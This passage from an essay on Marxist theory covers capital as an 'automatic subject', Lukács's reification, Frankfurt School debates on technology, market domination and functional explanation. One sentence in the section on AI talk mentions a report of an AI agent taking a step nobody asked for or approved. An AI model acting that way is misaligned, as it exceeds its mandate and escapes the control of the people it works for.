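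The compulsion is also weaker than Marx suggests when he describes the capitalist as a man with a single motive. In *The Perceptual Physics of Capital*, an interview with Sean O'Brien, the Marxist scholar Beverley Best, whose book *The Automatic Fetish* appeared in 2024, describes cost price as the "baseline of viability." Cost price is what a firm pays for its materials, equipment and labor. A firm that keeps falling below this baseline will close, but one that stays a little above it can survive even if its owner wants nothing more. In the example, the first owner's new looms raised the standard that the second had to meet, but nothing forced the second to seek the greatest possible profit. A patent, a cartel or a distant market could have spared him from having to meet even that standard.

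Competition also doesn't explain why the first owner bought the looms. He was earning £50 a week, and no one had undercut him. He may have wanted more, or he may have been afraid that his neighbor would buy them first. Marx's answer, in the *Grundrisse*, was that competition carries out the inner laws of capital but does not invent them. The example doesn't need such laws. It needs only one ambitious or nervous owner and a market in which the other owners cannot ignore him.

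### Money that seems to grow by itself

The second owner borrowed to buy his looms. Suppose the lender gave him £1,000 at 5 percent and got £1,050 back after a year. He used her money to make a profit of, say, £100, and paid her half of it. She saw her £1,000 become £1,050 without seeing the looms or the weavers. Marx writes this circuit as M–M′, "money that is worth more money." It shortens M–C–M′ by leaving out everything between the two sums.

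In the third volume, Marx calls interest-bearing capital an automatic fetish and, in a phrase that O'Brien and Best discuss, "the mother of every insane form." As with the bootmaker's price, though, part of the appearance is real. The lender's £1,000 would have earned nothing if nobody had worked with it, but the mill owner owes her £50 even if his weavers stand idle. An owner who would have been content to cover his costs must now cover the interest too. The passage therefore gives some support to the owners' reading, since the pressure on him comes from a person with a legal claim. Marx considers M–M′, where capital looks most like a living thing, its most misleading form.

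Best takes the title of her book from this passage and extends the idea to the whole third volume. She argues that surplus value is never directly visible. A manager sees costs, prices and profits, a lender sees interest, and a landlord sees rent, and each form hides the work that she thinks produces the gain. She calls this the "perceptual physics" of capital, to stress that the economy itself produces the distortion and that it is not just a mistake people make. This agrees with Marx on fetishism. A capitalist thinks in terms of cost and price because he could not run a mill any other way.

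Best also describes a tourism worker in a European city where residents have protested against mass tourism. He depends for his living on the industry that is making his city unlivable, and he wants a balance between visitors and residents. Here Best draws a much stronger conclusion, that such a balance is a "logical impossibility" under capitalism because laws can treat the effects of capital's movement but not its causes. Competition among landlords and hotels may well work against it. But how long a city can keep the balance depends on what the city taxes and forbids and on how owners respond, and nobody can deduce that in advance from the concept of capital.

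Jordan Ecker goes further in *Inhuman Intelligence*, his review of the book for the Cleveland Review of Books, writing that on Best's interpretation the world "is already animated by a misaligned artificial intelligence." The comparison with AI is Ecker's, not Marx's, and he makes it because, in his view, capital organizes human work according to a coherent logic that individuals cannot see from where they stand. But a coherent logic is not enough to make something an intelligence. Ecker himself quotes the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design." That description fits the two mills and doesn't require that anything is thinking.

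Ecker's account of falling profits is harder to fit with his conclusion. If surplus value comes only from workers, a firm that spends less on workers and more on machines gains an advantage over its rivals but shrinks the source of profit for all of them. Marx thought that the general rate of profit therefore tends to fall, though he listed forces that work against the tendency, and Marxists still dispute whether it exists. If he was right, capitalists lower the general rate of profit by each pursuing their own. An intelligence that wanted profit and directed them all would presumably stop them. The two mill owners could not stop each other from buying looms, even though the looms made neither of them richer.

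## Reification and technological rationality

The two mill owners had to calculate, so they recorded looms, yarn and weavers' hours in their books as sums of money that could be compared. In *Reification and the Consciousness of the Proletariat*, Lukács (1923) asked what this kind of calculation does to the people who live by it. Reification is his term for what happens when "a relation between people takes on the character of a thing" and seems to obey laws of its own.

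### Measured work

Lukács took this idea from Marx's passage on fetishism and combined it with Max Weber's theory of rationalization, the spread of calculation and fixed rules into areas that custom or personal judgment used to govern. Weber had argued that a firm with expensive machinery needs courts and officials as predictable as its machines. He imagined a judge as a vending machine that takes in files and fees at the top and dispenses a judgment at the bottom.

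A bootmaker in his own shop cuts, stitches and soles, and takes longer over difficult leather. Suppose a factory splits the same work into forty operations and allows fifty seconds for each seam. The time for a seam used to be a rough average of how long the work took, but now it is a fixed quota that the stitcher has to meet. Her habits and bad days matter only as what Lukács calls "mere sources of error." The process is already running when she arrives, and she adapts to it. Lukács calls her attitude contemplative, meaning that she watches and tends a process whose laws she cannot change.

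Mass labor of this kind was not new, but Lukács thinks earlier cases, such as canal building in Egypt and the mines of Rome, remained exceptions in societies that organized most of life differently. Under capitalism the same attitude reaches people who never enter a factory. A civil servant applies rules without asking what each case is about, and a journalist sells his powers of expression separately from his convictions. Lukács sees only a difference of degree between a worker facing a machine and an entrepreneur facing a new technology, because each calculates how to respond to something he takes as given.

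Lukács's account of reification extends the system reading from prices to habits of mind. One of his arguments also counts against the agent reading. Each owner can calculate his own costs, but nobody can calculate the whole economy, and Lukács thinks capitalism depends on this ignorance. Anyone who fully understood the whole would have a monopoly, which would virtually abolish competition. In a crisis, the laws each firm relied on suddenly fail, and people discover that only chance had held the parts together.

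Lukács is less convincing on what workers think. He infers their passivity from the way factories organize work, with little evidence from the workers themselves. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer whose time studies Lukács had in mind, complained that workers deliberately held back output. They were influencing the work process, and Taylor wanted to stop them. Lukács concedes in a note that the worker's subjection looks complete only to the individual, and that it came out of a long struggle between classes. If workers kept getting around quotas under Taylor's system, Lukács would be wrong to call them "contemplative".

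### Self-knowledge as a remedy

Lukács expected workers, whom reification affects most, to overcome it. In the essay's third part, *The Standpoint of the Proletariat*, he returns to the length of the working day. The employer sees a tenth hour as one more unit of something he buys, but it is an hour of the worker's life, and she can't treat it as a mere quantity for long. She can therefore discover that what the employer records as a thing is a relation between the two of them.

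A worker who learns that she has been living as a commodity may stop behaving like one, so a correct description can change her in a way it could not change a loom. Lukács puts this more strongly, writing that "the act of consciousness overthrows the objective form of its object." But he thinks workers must also abolish wage labor in practice, and he quotes Marx's remark that force decides between the employer's right to a long working day and the worker's right to a short one.

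Most workers in 1923 did not think the way this argument required. Lukács therefore attributed an "imputed" consciousness to the working class, the one it would have if it understood its position. In his *Preface to the New Edition, 1967*, he admitted that only a miracle could have turned this consciousness into revolutionary practice. He also said he had tried to "out-Hegel Hegel" by treating the proletariat as both the maker of history and the mind that comes to understand it.

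Marx had separated objectification from alienation in the 1844 manuscripts, and Lukács called his own failure to do so a "fundamental and crude error". Even speaking objectifies a thought, he points out, so if objectification were alienation, no revolution could end it. He suspected that the mistake had helped to make the book popular, because it made a complaint about capitalism sound like a complaint about the human condition. Without this mistake, his thesis is narrower. A runner who times her laps turns her effort into a number, but the number gives nobody power over her. The stitcher's fifty seconds matter because she loses her wage if she cannot keep to them.

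### From mastering nature to mastering people

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, leading members of the Frankfurt School of social philosophers, looked for the origins of the problem before capitalism. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, written in American exile during the Second World War, they argue that people once used reason to judge which ends are worth having, but now use it only to find the means to any end at all. To control a thing, people treat it as material and ignore whatever else it might be. They must also control themselves by suppressing impulses that get in the way, and they can then come to treat other people as material too.

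Horkheimer and Adorno illustrate this with Odysseus, who sails past the Sirens by plugging his crew's ears with wax and having himself tied to the mast. The rowers hear nothing and keep working, while their master hears the song but can't act on it. To master the danger, he gives up his own freedom as well as theirs.

If they are right, the power Marx described is older than capital and could outlive it, so neither a change of owners nor the end of the market would be enough to end it. But the step from controlling nature to controlling people needs more support than a story provides. A dike controls a river and may leave the people behind it freer. Ancient Rome had few machines and many slaves, while some of the most mechanized countries today have strong legal protection for workers. A defender could reply that domination has become subtler, but if every decline in open coercion counts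 as a gain in subtlety, no observation could count against the theory. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Marcuse or Habermas* (1996), values such theories as an antidote to faith in progress but finds them "too indiscriminate" to guide any reform of technology.

Marcuse, their colleague, thought that technology could be different. His 1941 essay "Some Social Implications of Modern Technology" describes a driver who follows the highway map and the road signs. Somebody has already done his thinking for him, and he will travel best if he obeys. Marcuse still thought then that the same techniques could serve either freedom or authoritarian rule. By *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he had rejected the idea that technology is neutral and argued that the aims of a class society enter into its design. Feenberg, in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, quotes him as calling technology "the great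 vehicle of reification" but also counting it, along with science, among the chief means of setting people free.

Marcuse's best argument concerns efficiency, the ratio of output to input. That definition holds in any society, but anyone who applies it must decide what counts as an input and who bears the burden of supplying it.

### A belt or a bench

Suppose twenty people can assemble 200 radios a day on a moving belt, where each repeats one task, or 190 at benches, where small teams build whole radios. Each radio sells for £2 more than its materials cost, so the belt brings in £400 a day and the benches £380. Wrist strain costs £30 a day in treatment and lost earnings on the belt, and £5 at the benches. The firm does better with the belt if the workers bear these costs, but better with the benches if the law makes the firm pay them, because the belt then yields £370 a day and the benches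 £375.

The figures are invented, but they show how the "efficient" design can change even when nothing in the workshop has changed. An economist would say that the first set of prices left out a cost, and that the law corrected it. Marcuse, following Marx, answers that capitalist markets normally leave out such costs. He sees the belt as part of a whole way of treating people and nature as raw material, and correcting one price would leave the rest in place. He wanted a new science and technology that would recognize potentialities in nature itself.

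Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the Frankfurt School, called this a romantic myth. In "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), he argued that tools extend the human body one function after another. On this view, technology is a project of the whole species rather than the invention of one class or period. According to Flood, in *Jürgen Habermas's Critique of Marxism*, Habermas counted control over nature among basic human interests, alongside identity and emancipation, so people would still need it under socialism.

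Habermas locates the fault in the spread of technical thinking. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he observes that money and administrative power let people coordinate without first agreeing about anything. This works for ordering copper wire, but it does damage when it replaces discussion in families, schools or politics, where people need to understand one another. Habermas calls this damage the colonization of the lifeworld. He could therefore accept the assembly belt as a way to build radios, but he would object if the methods used to time a solderer were also used to decide how a teacher should spend her morning.

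The workers might answer that the belt has already settled things they would have liked to discuss, such as whether they can talk or stop for a minute. Feenberg similarly objects that Habermas can criticize technology for reaching beyond its proper sphere, but not for how it is designed within that sphere. He adds that Habermas himself conceded in 1968 that "social interests still determine the direction, functions, and pace of technical progress." Agger's *Marcuse & Habermas on New Science* (1976) also sides with Marcuse, arguing that he was closer to Marx and that Habermas's view led to reformism. Even if Marcuse was closer to Marx, that doesn't make Habermas wrong about technology.

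Feenberg keeps Habermas's boundary and adds Marcuse's criticism of design, but not his idea of a new science. Replacing a conveyor belt with benches, for example, requires no new physics. Engineers often have several designs that would work, and when these benefit different people, the choice is political as well as technical.

Feenberg's example of low overpasses is weaker than it looks. He repeats Langdon Winner's account, in which the New York planner Robert Moses kept poor people from the Long Island beaches by building overpasses a little too low for city buses. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later objected that the rules for these parkways excluded buses anyway. If so, the overpasses added little to the written rules. Infant formula is a better example. Doctors in the 1930s and 1940s discouraged breastfeeding because they mistakenly believed formula was healthier, and where the water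 was impure, formula spread diarrhea. Feenberg presents this as technology intruding on family life, although the doctors' mistake and the impure water did much of the harm.

Evidence about who chooses the belt could also help decide among the three. Lenin recommended Taylor's methods to Soviet industry in 1918, which seems to favor Habermas, since a state that had expropriated the capitalists wanted the same technique. Marcuse could reply that Soviet managers also wanted control over their workers. Cooperatives that choose their own equipment would be a fairer test. Marcuse's claim that the belt expresses class rule would be hard to defend if they kept installing belts when benches were available. If they regularly chose benches and stayed in business, it would be hard to defend Habermas's view that production technology is neutral in its own sphere.

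Feenberg's argument depends on the alternatives being ones that firms could actually adopt. Volvo tried one at Uddevalla in Sweden, where small teams assembled whole cars. It closed the plant in 1993 after a few years, and researchers disagreed about whether the teams had been less productive than an assembly line. A firm whose rivals use conveyor belts may be unable to afford bench assembly even if its owner prefers it, just as the Staffordshire masters said they could not afford shorter hours.

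The radio workshop can also help distinguish the owners' reading from the system reading. Once the law makes the firm pay for injuries, benches earn £5 a day more than the belt. If the manager then switches to benches, he was responding to costs. If he keeps the belt, he is giving up money, perhaps because the belt lets him set the pace. Feenberg (1992), in *Subversive Rationalization*, leans toward the owners' reading when he writes of the power of the "masters of technical systems," though he counts military leaders, physicians and engineers among them as well as corporate heads.

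### Reification in talk about AI

Critics now use Lukács's term against how people talk about AI. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* applies it to the Singularity, the idea that superhuman intelligence will soon transform the world beyond recognition. The essay starts from a paper by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, who regard large language models (the systems behind chatbots) as social technologies comparable to markets and bureaucracies. The essay adds that these models are products of human labor that people mistake for autonomous agents on a course nobody can alter.

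Its main evidence is the history of the idea. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described four routes to a Singularity: computers might wake up by themselves, networks might wake up together with their users, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human intellect. Compact argues that only the first route survived in popular discussion because it is the most fetishized, since it leaves people out. That may be part of the reason, but the first route is also easier to imagine because computing has advanced much faster than the biological improvement of intelligence. Explaining why a belief became popular also does not show that it is false.

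The charge of reification works well against a statement like "AI will eliminate these jobs", which leaves out the employer who buys the software and dismisses the clerks. It works less well against a report that an AI agent, given a goal, took a step that nobody had asked for or approved. People built the system and wrote the text it learned from, but that doesn't establish who chose the step. Lazar's test, whether anyone effectively controls what the system does, suggests a reply to Compact. The system's human origins don't establish that anyone does, just as bootmakers help make the price of boots without any of them being able to set it.

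If Compact's argument about AI is right, it gives equal reason to doubt Ecker's claim that capital is already a misaligned artificial intelligence. Calling capital an agent is reification as Lukács defines it, because it treats relations between people as a being with a will.

Compact also observes that the leaders of the technology industry believe in the Singularity most fervently, while the public is unenthusiastic. This fits Lukács only loosely. He thought that capitalists overestimate their own part in events, but an executive who calls AI unstoppable is denying that he has a part. Lukács can explain this too, because he says that bourgeois thought swings between great individuals who make history and natural laws that nobody can change. With both explanations, though, he could account for almost anything an executive said about AI. It would be more informative to see whether a company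 that calls AI unstoppable ever stops work on one of its own systems.

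## Whether a market can dominate when no one is the master

An executive who calls AI unstoppable and an employer who blames the market for a wage cut both deny having a choice. If the employer is right, it is hard to say who has power over his workers. Political philosophers have debated this mainly within republicanism, a tradition that takes its idea of freedom from ancient Rome, where a free person was someone without a master.

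### Pettit's definition and the price of bread

Philip Pettit, the Irish philosopher who has done most to revive this tradition, holds that one agent dominates another when he can interfere in her choices and she does not control how he uses that power. *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (Pettit and Mantzavinos 2021) illustrates this with Nora, the banker's wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her do almost anything she likes, and when he forbids her macaroons she can hide them in her skirts. But law and custom let him stop her whenever he chooses, so he would dominate her even if he never interfered.

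Only an agent can dominate in this sense, because it must be able to choose whether to interfere and have some idea of whom its choice will affect. *Up Close and Personal*, an essay that defends Pettit's approach, describes a kidnapper who forces someone at gunpoint to guard a prisoner. The guard does not dominate the prisoner, because the kidnapper decides whether to hold him.

Suppose a baker takes in £8,000 a week. She pays £4,400 for flour, rent and fuel, and £700 to each of four assistants, which leaves her £800. Then the supermarkets in her town, competing with one another for shoppers, lower the price of bread by a tenth. She has to match it, so her takings fall to £7,200 and nothing is left for her. If she needs £400 a week to live on, she must cut each wage to £600 or close the bakery.

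By Pettit's definition, the baker dominates her assistants, because she can cut their pay or dismiss them and they do not control whether she does. But nobody seems to dominate the baker. The supermarkets were competing for customers and the shoppers wanted cheap bread, and none of them decided what would happen to her.

Some writers go further and say that markets protect people from domination. The student in Pettit and Mantzavinos's dialogue quotes Franz Böhm, a founder of the Freiburg School of economics, who thought that no device in history had done more than competition to strip people of power. A baker's assistant who can get the same job across the street has less to fear from the baker. According to *Up Close and Personal*, Pettit himself has suggested that a well-functioning labor market or a basic income could end employers' domination. The essay questions this, because even a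 worker who finds a new job at once loses her standing in the old one and gets a similar boss.

### Everyone at the mercy of the market

William Clare Roberts, in *Marx's Inferno* (2017), reads Marx as a republican who found domination in the market itself. His premise is that people are unfree when their living depends on decisions that they cannot control and that others make as they please. Everyone who must sell to live depends on such decisions, because buyers can go elsewhere. The baker has to watch the supermarkets' prices much as Nora has to watch her husband's mood. The market therefore dominates all these sellers, capitalists included.

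This argument needs no mysterious agent, because shoppers and rival sellers make the decisions. But it works only if people can dominate someone without knowing whom they affect, and then almost any free choice might dominate somebody. A singer, for example, depends on an audience that may stop coming, but her listeners don't owe her their evenings. Roberts could answer that she is at their mercy only if she has no other way to make a living. That is a good answer, but it shifts the complaint from the audience's freedom to her lack of an alternative. The argument also implies that the baker's own assistants are among the people who dominate her if they buy their bread at the supermarket.

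Postone's *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993) builds on Marx's labor theory of value to examine the standard by which a market measures work. Suppose new machinery halves the time it normally takes to make a loaf of bread. An hour's work by the old method then counts as only half an hour. Once every bakery has the machinery, an hour's work counts as an hour again, but it has to produce twice as many loaves. People created this standard by working and trading, and it now compels all of them, whatever their class, to keep pace with it.

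Competition produces this pressure whether or not Marx's theory of value is correct, but Postone's account is weaker at explaining what happens inside the bakery. The baker and her assistants are all subject to the same standard, but only she can dismiss the others.

### Class and competition together

Mau (2021), in *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, tries to account for both facts. His title comes from a passage in *Capital* on how owners keep control once violence has separated workers from land and tools. Violence acts on people's bodies and ideology on their beliefs, but Mau thinks that economic power acts on their surroundings, by changing what they must do to live. A slave is kept alive by his master and works out of fear, whereas a wage worker has to keep himself alive, so he looks for an employer without anyone forcing him.

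Mau argues that control over what people need to live is a way of making them act. Most people can get those things only by selling their work, while firms must match their competitors' prices and methods to survive. Workers and owners must therefore both do what is profitable. He calls the power of owners over workers vertical and the pressure of competition horizontal, and insists that neither can be reduced to the other. In the bakery, the baker responds to horizontal pressure by cutting wages, which she can do because her assistants have no ovens of their own. If people are queuing for their jobs, she can cut deeper. If she closes, a surviving rival may buy her ovens cheaply. Mau concludes that unemployment and crises strengthen capital's power, although Marx had once expected a crisis to break it.

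This account describes the wage cut better than Roberts or Postone does. Mau is less clear about who holds the power. He attributes it to a "social logic" and defines power as an ability to make people do things. But a hard winter also makes people gather wood, so he needs a reason not to call that power.

Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage*, denies that a structure can dominate anyone. He imagines someone who pushes women, and only women, into pits. A passing man demands an extortionate price to help one of them out. Vrousalis calls the pusher a regulator, who makes the domination structural, but it is the man who dominates the woman in the pit. Similarly, a cathedral's roof may enable its walls to support each other without supporting them itself.

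On his account, the baker dominates her assistants because they can work only with her permission, which she gives only if their work is profitable. The state makes this domination structural by enforcing her ownership. But on this view, upholding her power does not amount to having it, so neither the state's property law nor the market is the master here.

Vrousalis also explains how owners can have power as a class without conspiring. He describes a prison with 990 prisoners and ten guards, some of whom are former prisoners who squeezed out through gaps in the cells. Each guard enforces discipline for his own benefit, and the proportion of guards stays at about one percent though nobody planned it. The guards have collective power over the prisoners without any shared intention.

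A weakness of this view is that it explains little about the baker's own trouble. Vrousalis holds that being constrained by a structure does not make a guard or a slave owner unfree in that role. He could add that a bank dominates the baker if she depends on its loans, because he thinks capital can control people's work through credit as well as wages. But if she has no debts, on his view she may lose her livelihood without anyone dominating her.

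### How much choice the baker has

*Up Close and Personal* agrees that only persons and organized groups dominate, and defends this against the political theorist Michael Thompson. Thompson argues that when a factory owner moves production abroad for cheaper labor, the logic of the economy dictates the move whatever the owner's character, so the workers depend less on him than on the system. The essay replies that an owner with no economic choices could still harass his workers or interfere in their politics. It also denies that competition usually removes those choices. Following the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, it counts a choice as involuntary only if every alternative would push the chooser below some minimum level of well-being, which lower profits rarely do.

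A small baker is a harder case than a factory owner. If she could close the shop and live decently on a supermarket wage, she chooses to cut wages to £600. If she would lose her home by closing, she does not choose freely, and is like the guard at gunpoint, except that there is no kidnapper. But competition cannot explain a further cut to £500, which would restore her old income of £800, so she is responsible for the last £100 each assistant loses even if she is not responsible for the cut to £600. *Up Close and Personal* can therefore show that she dominates her assistants, but if she would lose her home by closing, it must treat part of their loss as a misfortune for which no dominator is responsible. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital*, a paper on Mau and the German Marx scholar Michael Heinrich, discusses the similar question of how far capitalists are responsible when the market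 strongly conditions what they do.

The essay's hardest example is towns that cut regulations in the hope of attracting a new Amazon headquarters. They did so before any company had power over them. The essay answers that such towns are inviting someone to dominate them, and that anyone who opposes personal domination can also oppose the conditions that lead towns to do this. This explains what is wrong with the competition between towns, but it doesn't identify anyone who dominated the towns that changed their laws and never got the headquarters.

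*Slavery with extra steps* (2024) tries to cover such cases by extending Pettit's theory. It argues that market relations and slavery involve the same specific harm, which it calls the "logic of domination," though different features of each produce it. It connects the two through Pettit's idea of discursive control, roughly a person's ability to take part in discussions that affect her and have her reasons count. The bakery suggests why this might help. The assistants can plead with the baker, but she can answer that the price leaves her no choice, and she has no one to plead with about the price. But nobody can reason with a river either, so the extension has to explain why people are owed a hearing in a market.

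The views give different answers for the bakery, and their remedies differ even where they name the same dominator.

| View | Who suffers domination | Who or what dominates them | What would free them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettit | The assistants | The baker | A say over her decisions, or other jobs they can easily take |
| Roberts | The baker and the assistants | The people whose buying and selling they depend on | A living that does not depend on sales |
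| Postone | The baker and the assistants | The standard of labor time | An economy that no longer measures wealth by labor time |
| Mau | The assistants as a class, and the baker through competition | Capital, as a social logic | Common control over what people need to live |
| Vrousalis | The assistants | The baker, with the state upholding her power | Incomes that do not depend on an owner's profit |
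| *Up Close and Personal* | The assistants | The baker | Changes to the property and company law behind her power |

Vrousalis's remedy would keep market prices. He borrows from the political theorist Joseph Carens, who imagined firms that seek profits while taxes equalize everyone's income afterwards. The baker would still learn from the price that others can supply bread more cheaply, and she might still close, but neither she nor her assistants would be poorer as a result. But people would have to act on prices without gaining by it, and Carens relied on their sense of duty to motivate them.

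Suppose instead that the assistants win a veto over their pay, inspect the accounts and agree to £600. By Pettit's definition, the baker no longer dominates them on wages, though each is £100 a week poorer. Roberts would say the market still dominates them. Pettit and Roberts disagree about whether that £100 is a loss of freedom or only of money.

### Why the weather is not a tyrant

A bad harvest could also cost the baker £800 a week by raising the price of flour. She depends on flour as much as on customers, and she can no more control the rain than the price of bread. Yet the weather does not dominate her, so harm, dependence and lack of control are not enough for domination.

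Markets do differ from weather. *Which Markets, Whose Rationality?* (Reamer 2023) treats markets as devices open to many kinds of political influence rather than as abstract, impersonal mechanisms. Mau points out that capital's power comes partly from its own exercise. When the baker cuts her price, she adds to the pressure on the next baker, whereas buying a coat doesn't make the winter colder. But a traffic jam has these features too. It consists of what drivers do, each new driver makes it worse, and a city can relieve it, yet it doesn't have power over the people it delays in the way a master does.

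By Lazar's test, a holder of power must at least have been able to do otherwise, and the jam could not. Meeting this condition need not require human intentions. A guard dog whose owner has died may still let familiar people into a yard and keep a stranger out, going to the back gate if the stranger tries it. The dog selects among responses and changes them when somebody gets around it. When a cheaper method spreads among rivals, as it did to the second mill owner, their separate decisions fully explain the change, though the market can seem to be responding as the dog does. To call the market a holder of power, we would need to find it blocking the baker's escape in ways those decisions do not explain.

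The market could still wrong people without being a master. Nora's case shows that domination does not require harm. Dependence is not always objectionable, since patients depend on surgeons, and a lack of control is a grievance only where somebody could have had control. People seem to be wronged when they depend on terms that they could help to set but have no say in. By that standard, some complaints about the effects of the weather are fair too. If the town could afford a fund to cover wages after bad harvests and its council refuses to set one up, the assistants have a fair complaint against the council.

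Waheed Hussain took a similar approach in *Living with the Invisible Hand* (2023). He argued that markets govern people as states do and therefore need a comparable justification, even though their authority is impersonal. On this view, the baker can object to the rules of the bread market without proving that the market dominates her.

Changing those rules may put a person in charge, as Marx saw when he wrote that social power taken from things must go to persons. Suppose the council fixes the price of a loaf at its old level. The baker can pay £700 again if her customers keep buying, and she can now argue with an official, who can refuse her. The poorest shoppers pay more for bread. Whether this leaves her freer depends on how much control she and the shoppers have over the council.

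## Whether "what capital wants" explains anything

Suppose the baker's town elects a new council, which scraps the fixed price of bread. The supermarkets gain, and someone might say that capital wanted the price control gone. That could mean that the supermarkets lobbied for the change. It could also mean that capital tends to get what it needs whether or not anyone lobbies for it, as Marx's phrase "automatic subject" might suggest. The supermarkets' gain doesn't show which explanation is true, if either is. The new council may simply have wanted to save the cost of inspecting bakeries.

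### From benefit to cause

The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster thought that Marx and his followers kept treating the benefit of a thing as its cause. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, published in the London Review of Books, he complains of Marxist sociologists who explain schooling by its usefulness in making children into docile workers, and crime by its usefulness in supplying scapegoats. Schools may well make children docile, but they could still exist because parents wanted their children to read.

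Philosophers call an account of something by its beneficial effects a functional explanation. It seems to run backwards in time, since effects come after their causes. Elster's answer, in a chapter of Roemer's *Analytical Marxism* (1986), is that the thing to be explained must be a recurring pattern, so that its effects today can help to keep it going tomorrow. In his books he lists five conditions for explaining a practice in this way:

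1. The practice has a certain effect.
2. The effect benefits some group.
3. The people who keep up the practice do not intend the effect.
4. The group that benefits does not recognize that the practice causes the effect.
5. The effect maintains the practice through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group.

If people see the benefit of a practice and act to get it, their intention explains the practice, and talk of functions adds nothing. Dark moths become more common on sooty tree trunks without anyone intending it. Birds overlook them, so they leave more offspring than pale moths do, and the offspring are dark.

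Elster's article "Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" (1982), which Greg's Philosophy Blog (2012) summarizes, distinguishes this kind of explanation from the much weaker claim that institutions often have benefits nobody planned or noticed. Few people would dispute that claim. The problem arises when a writer shows that an institution has a benefit and treats this as an explanation without showing the feedback loop.

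### The Factory Acts of 1833 to 1850

Elster's main example is the series of laws that limited working hours in British textile mills. Özgür (2012) writes in *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act* that most people regard the 1833 act as the first effective one.

| Act | Main provisions for textile mills |
|---|---|
| 1833 | No work under the age of nine, except in silk mills; nine hours a day for children under 13; twelve hours and no night work for those aged 13 to 17; four government inspectors |
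| 1844 | Six and a half hours a day for most children under 13, who could now start at eight; twelve hours for women |
| 1847 | Ten hours for women and for young people aged 13 to 17, from May 1848 |
| 1850 | Ten and a half hours on weekdays for the same groups, within a fixed twelve-hour period, and an early finish on Saturdays |

None of these acts limited men's hours directly, though a mill could not easily run without its women and children. Some employers had been spreading the legal ten hours over a much longer day, in shifting relays, so an inspector could hardly ever prove that a particular woman had worked too long. Parliament fixed the twelve-hour period in 1850 for this reason.

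Marx gives two accounts of these laws in his chapter on the working day. In one, a legal limit on hours is "the product of a protracted civil war, more or less dissembled," between capitalists and workers. Mill workers agitated for shorter hours for decades, and the Chartists, who wanted the vote for working men, took up their demand. In 1846 and 1847 the workers found allies among Tory landowners, who wanted revenge on the manufacturers for the repeal of the duties on imported corn. A historian can check whether these groups did these things and whether their actions changed votes in Parliament.

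In the other account, capital needed the laws. Marx writes that, apart from the workers' movement, limits on factory labor came from "the same necessity which spread guano over the English fields." Farmers had exhausted the soil and had to import fertilizer, and mill owners were exhausting the population. Labor is more expensive when spinners wear out at 35 instead of 50, because they have to be replaced sooner, so a shorter day seems to be in capital's own interest.

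Guano is an odd comparison, though, because a farmer who spreads it gets the bigger crop himself, whereas a mill owner who avoids overworking his spinners may lose them to another employer next year. Suppose a hundred mills draw on one town's workers. An extra hour a day brings a mill £50 a year but does £200 of damage to the workforce, which costs each of the hundred mills £2. An owner therefore gains £48 by adding the hour, whatever the others do. If they all add it, each gains £50 but loses £200, and together they lose £15,000 a year.

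As with the two potteries, a law would benefit the owners as a group, but no owner gains by sending his own workers home early. In *Class Agency under Conditions of Self-Enforcement*, Ertürk (2019) reads Marx's chapter as describing a commons problem among capitalists, and looks in it for clues to how a class becomes able to act together. Marx writes that "Après moi le déluge!" is the watchword of every capitalist, and that capital takes no account of workers' health unless society compels it.

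The benefit might still have been real, and many owners opposed the laws without expecting it, so the Factory Acts may come close to meeting Elster's first four conditions. They fail the fifth because Marx's second account doesn't explain how the future health of the workforce could have produced a majority in the House of Commons. Nielsen (1993), in *What is Alive and What is Dead in Marx and Marxism*, reports Elster's complaint that the laws appear "as if by magic" to meet capital's needs.

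Marx does say that capitalists and landlords ruled the state that passed these laws. If they voted for shorter hours to preserve the workforce, that would supply the missing step, but the explanation would then depend on their intentions and need evidence of them. Özgür notes that people have long questioned whether humanity motivated the supporters of the 1833 act. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the owners of large steam-powered mills stood to gain from it at the expense of water-powered rivals, which needed long hours to make up production lost to drought. If he was right, some capitalists wanted the law in order to hurt other capitalists.

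The benefit has a better chance of explaining why the acts lasted. Marx says that the regulated industries grew rapidly between 1853 and 1860 while their workers' health recovered, and that owners who had fought the laws now boasted of the contrast with unregulated trades. If they stopped opposing the laws because their mills were prospering, there was a feedback loop from the benefit to the laws. But the loop depended on owners noticing the benefit, so Elster's fourth condition fails, and the loop still doesn't explain why Parliament legislated in 1833.

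The seminar papers collected as Williams (2004), *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, include another of Elster's objections. A Marxist can explain what a state does by individual capitalists' interest in profit, by the whole class's interest in restraining them, or by capital's interest in looking legitimate even at the class's expense. The interest of the class can explain why Parliament passed the ten-hours bill in 1847, but if Parliament had rejected the bill, the profits of individual mill owners could have explained that. Since this kind of explanation fits either vote, it doesn't explain why Parliament passed the bill.

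### Cohen's defense

G. A. Cohen, the philosopher who wrote *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), agreed that Marx's central explanations were functional but thought they could be legitimate. He argued that someone can know that a benefit explains a practice before knowing how it does so. A person who has never heard of oxygen can be certain that a match lit because somebody struck it. Likewise, someone who knew no genetics but saw one insect species after another develop resistance to pesticides would rightly conclude that the resistance developed because it protected them.

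Cohen did not think that a thing's benefits always explain why it exists. In the chapter reprinted in Roemer's collection, he imagines ten communities without a religion, each close to falling apart. A prophet visits all ten, but only one takes up his teaching, because its members like his looks. The other nine perish. The surviving community needed a religion, but that need doesn't explain why it has one.

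He thought that a regular connection could justify the inference. A consequence law, in his sense, is a law that a practice appears whenever it would have a certain effect. Suppose large factories replace small workshops whenever larger scale would reduce costs, and not otherwise. We can then reasonably think that scale grew because it would reduce costs, even if we don't know whether managers planned the growth or small firms went bankrupt.

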